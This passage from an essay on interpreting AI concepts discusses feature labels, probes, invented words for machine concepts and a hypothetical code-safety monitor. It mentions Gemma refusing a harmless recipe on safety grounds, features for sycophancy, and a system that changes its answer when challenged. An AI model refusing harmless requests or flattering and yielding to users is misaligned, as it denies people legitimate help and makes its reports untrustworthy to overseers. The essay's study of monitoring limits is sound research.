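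If Burge is right, we cannot determine which concept the chatbot has even if we know everything about its internals, since his patient and the counterpart are the same inside but have different beliefs. Chalmers considers this kind of objection and suggests that an interpreter could also use facts about the surroundings. Alternatively, the interpreter could report only what depends on the system's internal states, which Chalmers thinks is enough for many purposes. He would often replace a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This is close to Loar's view that we explain what the patient does by how he himself conceives of his disease.

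### How a label on a feature can fail

Researchers often begin by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to something we can recognise. Chalmers describes a well-known 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. At one stage of its processing, the model represents each piece of text as a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers. Researchers trained a second network to convert this list into a much longer one, with up to 34 million entries, only about 100 of them active at once, and then to recover the original list from it. Because so few entries are active at a time, each is more likely to correspond to a single thing.

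To label an entry, the researchers looked at what activated it. One entry responded most strongly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially increased its activity, the model began to mention the bridge constantly. Both the information principle and the use principle therefore support this label. Just under half of the entries seemed to have recognisable meanings, but Claude itself did much of the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable.

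A label can fit every case researchers have looked at and still be wrong about others. Other bridges can activate the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, so the feature seems to cover more than its label suggests. Researchers gave the label "sycophancy" to another feature, which is active when the model flatters people. As Chalmers points out, a model can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, just as a vain person may never have thought about vanity. A log that listed this feature as a thought about sycophancy could therefore be wrong even if the feature predicted the model's behaviour perfectly.

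Queloz and Beckmann describe a clearer failure. Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. When they examined its internal processes, they found that it often relied on actors' names, because some actors had appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Replacing one actor's name with another's often reversed the model's classification. Labelling its internal state "believes that the review is positive" would have seemed accurate until an actor usually named in positive reviews appeared in a negative one.

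Researchers can guard against such failures by changing the internal state and observing the effect. In a study that Chalmers discusses, a network learned the board game Othello, and researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered the activity corresponding to a black piece on one square so that it corresponded to a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. This is good evidence that the network uses this activity to keep track of the board, and that the two don't merely vary together. But Othello has simple rules and a board that anyone can inspect. Such a test is much harder for concepts like safety or arthritis, where researchers may disagree about the right answer.

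An inactive feature also doesn't show that a model lacks the concept named in the feature's label, because several related features may together represent a single human concept. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has several features for Texas that together help it name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Queloz and Beckmann warn against assuming that a model performs a task in only one way. One study of GPT-2 found many sets of connections, with little overlap, that could each support the same task.

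For a feature labelled "arthritis", a researcher should therefore look beyond the passages that activate it most strongly. She could test it on descriptions of inflamed thigh muscles, sprained ankles and swollen joints that don't use the word. She could also try the French word "arthrite", since in another study that Chalmers mentions, a model handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. If the feature responds to inflamed thighs as strongly as to inflamed knees, and activating it makes the model recommend the same treatment for both, "tharthritis" would be a better label for what the model uses to sort patients.

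### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think researchers should expect to need invented words like this. They assume from the start that people and machines have different concepts, even when the concepts seem to match. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label it "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified. They worry that researchers like to find human concepts in machines, and that a familiar label makes them stop investigating.

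They also show how to teach a model a new word. The researcher adds the word to the model's vocabulary and collects pairs of answers in which one fits the intended meaning better. Training then adjusts the numbers that represent the new word until the model is more likely to give the better answer than the worse one when a request contains the word. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as before when the word isn't used.

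In one experiment, researchers used a new word to try to convey the human idea of variety to Gemma, a model from Google. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within 10. When the request included the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

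Another experiment went in the opposite direction. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each request and score them out of five, then trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The word should therefore express what Gemma treats as a good answer. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals, and when asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused on safety grounds, although the recipe was harmless.

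Burge complained that the word "tharthritis" has no recognised standards and adds nothing to what we know about the patient. The word for Gemma's idea of a good answer does better on the first point, because Gemma's scores provide a standard for applying it. But a word that changes how a model behaves may not help people to understand the model. We know a little from the refusal and the scores about which answers the word applies to, but we would have to study many more answers before we could use it confidently ourselves.

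Hewitt and colleagues argue that even if we could describe any machine concept with the words we already have, long descriptions would be clumsy and hard to combine. Someone who had to describe a house every time he mentioned one would have trouble talking about houseboats. This is a good reason to invent words for concepts we need often, but not for every small difference between a model and its users. In Marti and colleagues' experiments on common nouns, people differed a good deal in how they thought about finches and penguins, yet they manage with the ordinary words.

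A study of chess gives some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond what human players knew. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship title of some kind, so the players were unusually well prepared to learn.

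The grandmasters' improvement suggests that we can learn some concepts that are foreign to us. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks, like Beck, that some creatures have thoughts our language is unsuited to expressing. But four players are a small sample, and solving the positions doesn't show that a player now has the same concept as AlphaZero. They may have formed a different concept that leads to the same moves in those positions but not in others. To find out, we would have to test the player and AlphaZero on new positions where similar concepts lead to different moves, just as we would test a chatbot on cases involving thighs as well as knees.

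### "It believes this is safe"

A mismatch over safety can do more harm than one over rhyme schemes, because people may act on a report that a system believes something is safe. Suppose a company uses an AI system to check computer code before releasing it. Researchers have found an internal feature that is usually active when code is safe, and a monitoring tool reports "the system believes that this code is safe" whenever the feature is active. The engineers take "safe" in the public sense, to mean that an attacker could not exploit the code. But the feature may instead respond to code that resembles the safe examples in the system's training data.

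Testing may not reveal the difference. If 950 of 1,000 test programs are of a familiar kind, for which the two concepts agree, the label could be right about all 950 and wrong about the other 50, and still score 95%. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. She consults it because her patient is unusual, so even if the model scores 95% on a test of diagnosis, she doesn't know whether the test contained any cases like this one.

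The engineers also have no obvious reason to question the report, because it uses an ordinary word that they understand. If they ask the system whether the code is safe, it may define safety correctly and say yes. If one of them objects, it may change its answer whether or not she is right. They may discover that "safe" meant something else only when somebody attacks a program of the unfamiliar kind. If the system had reported that the code resembled programs that had been safe before, they would probably have checked the unfamiliar ones themselves.
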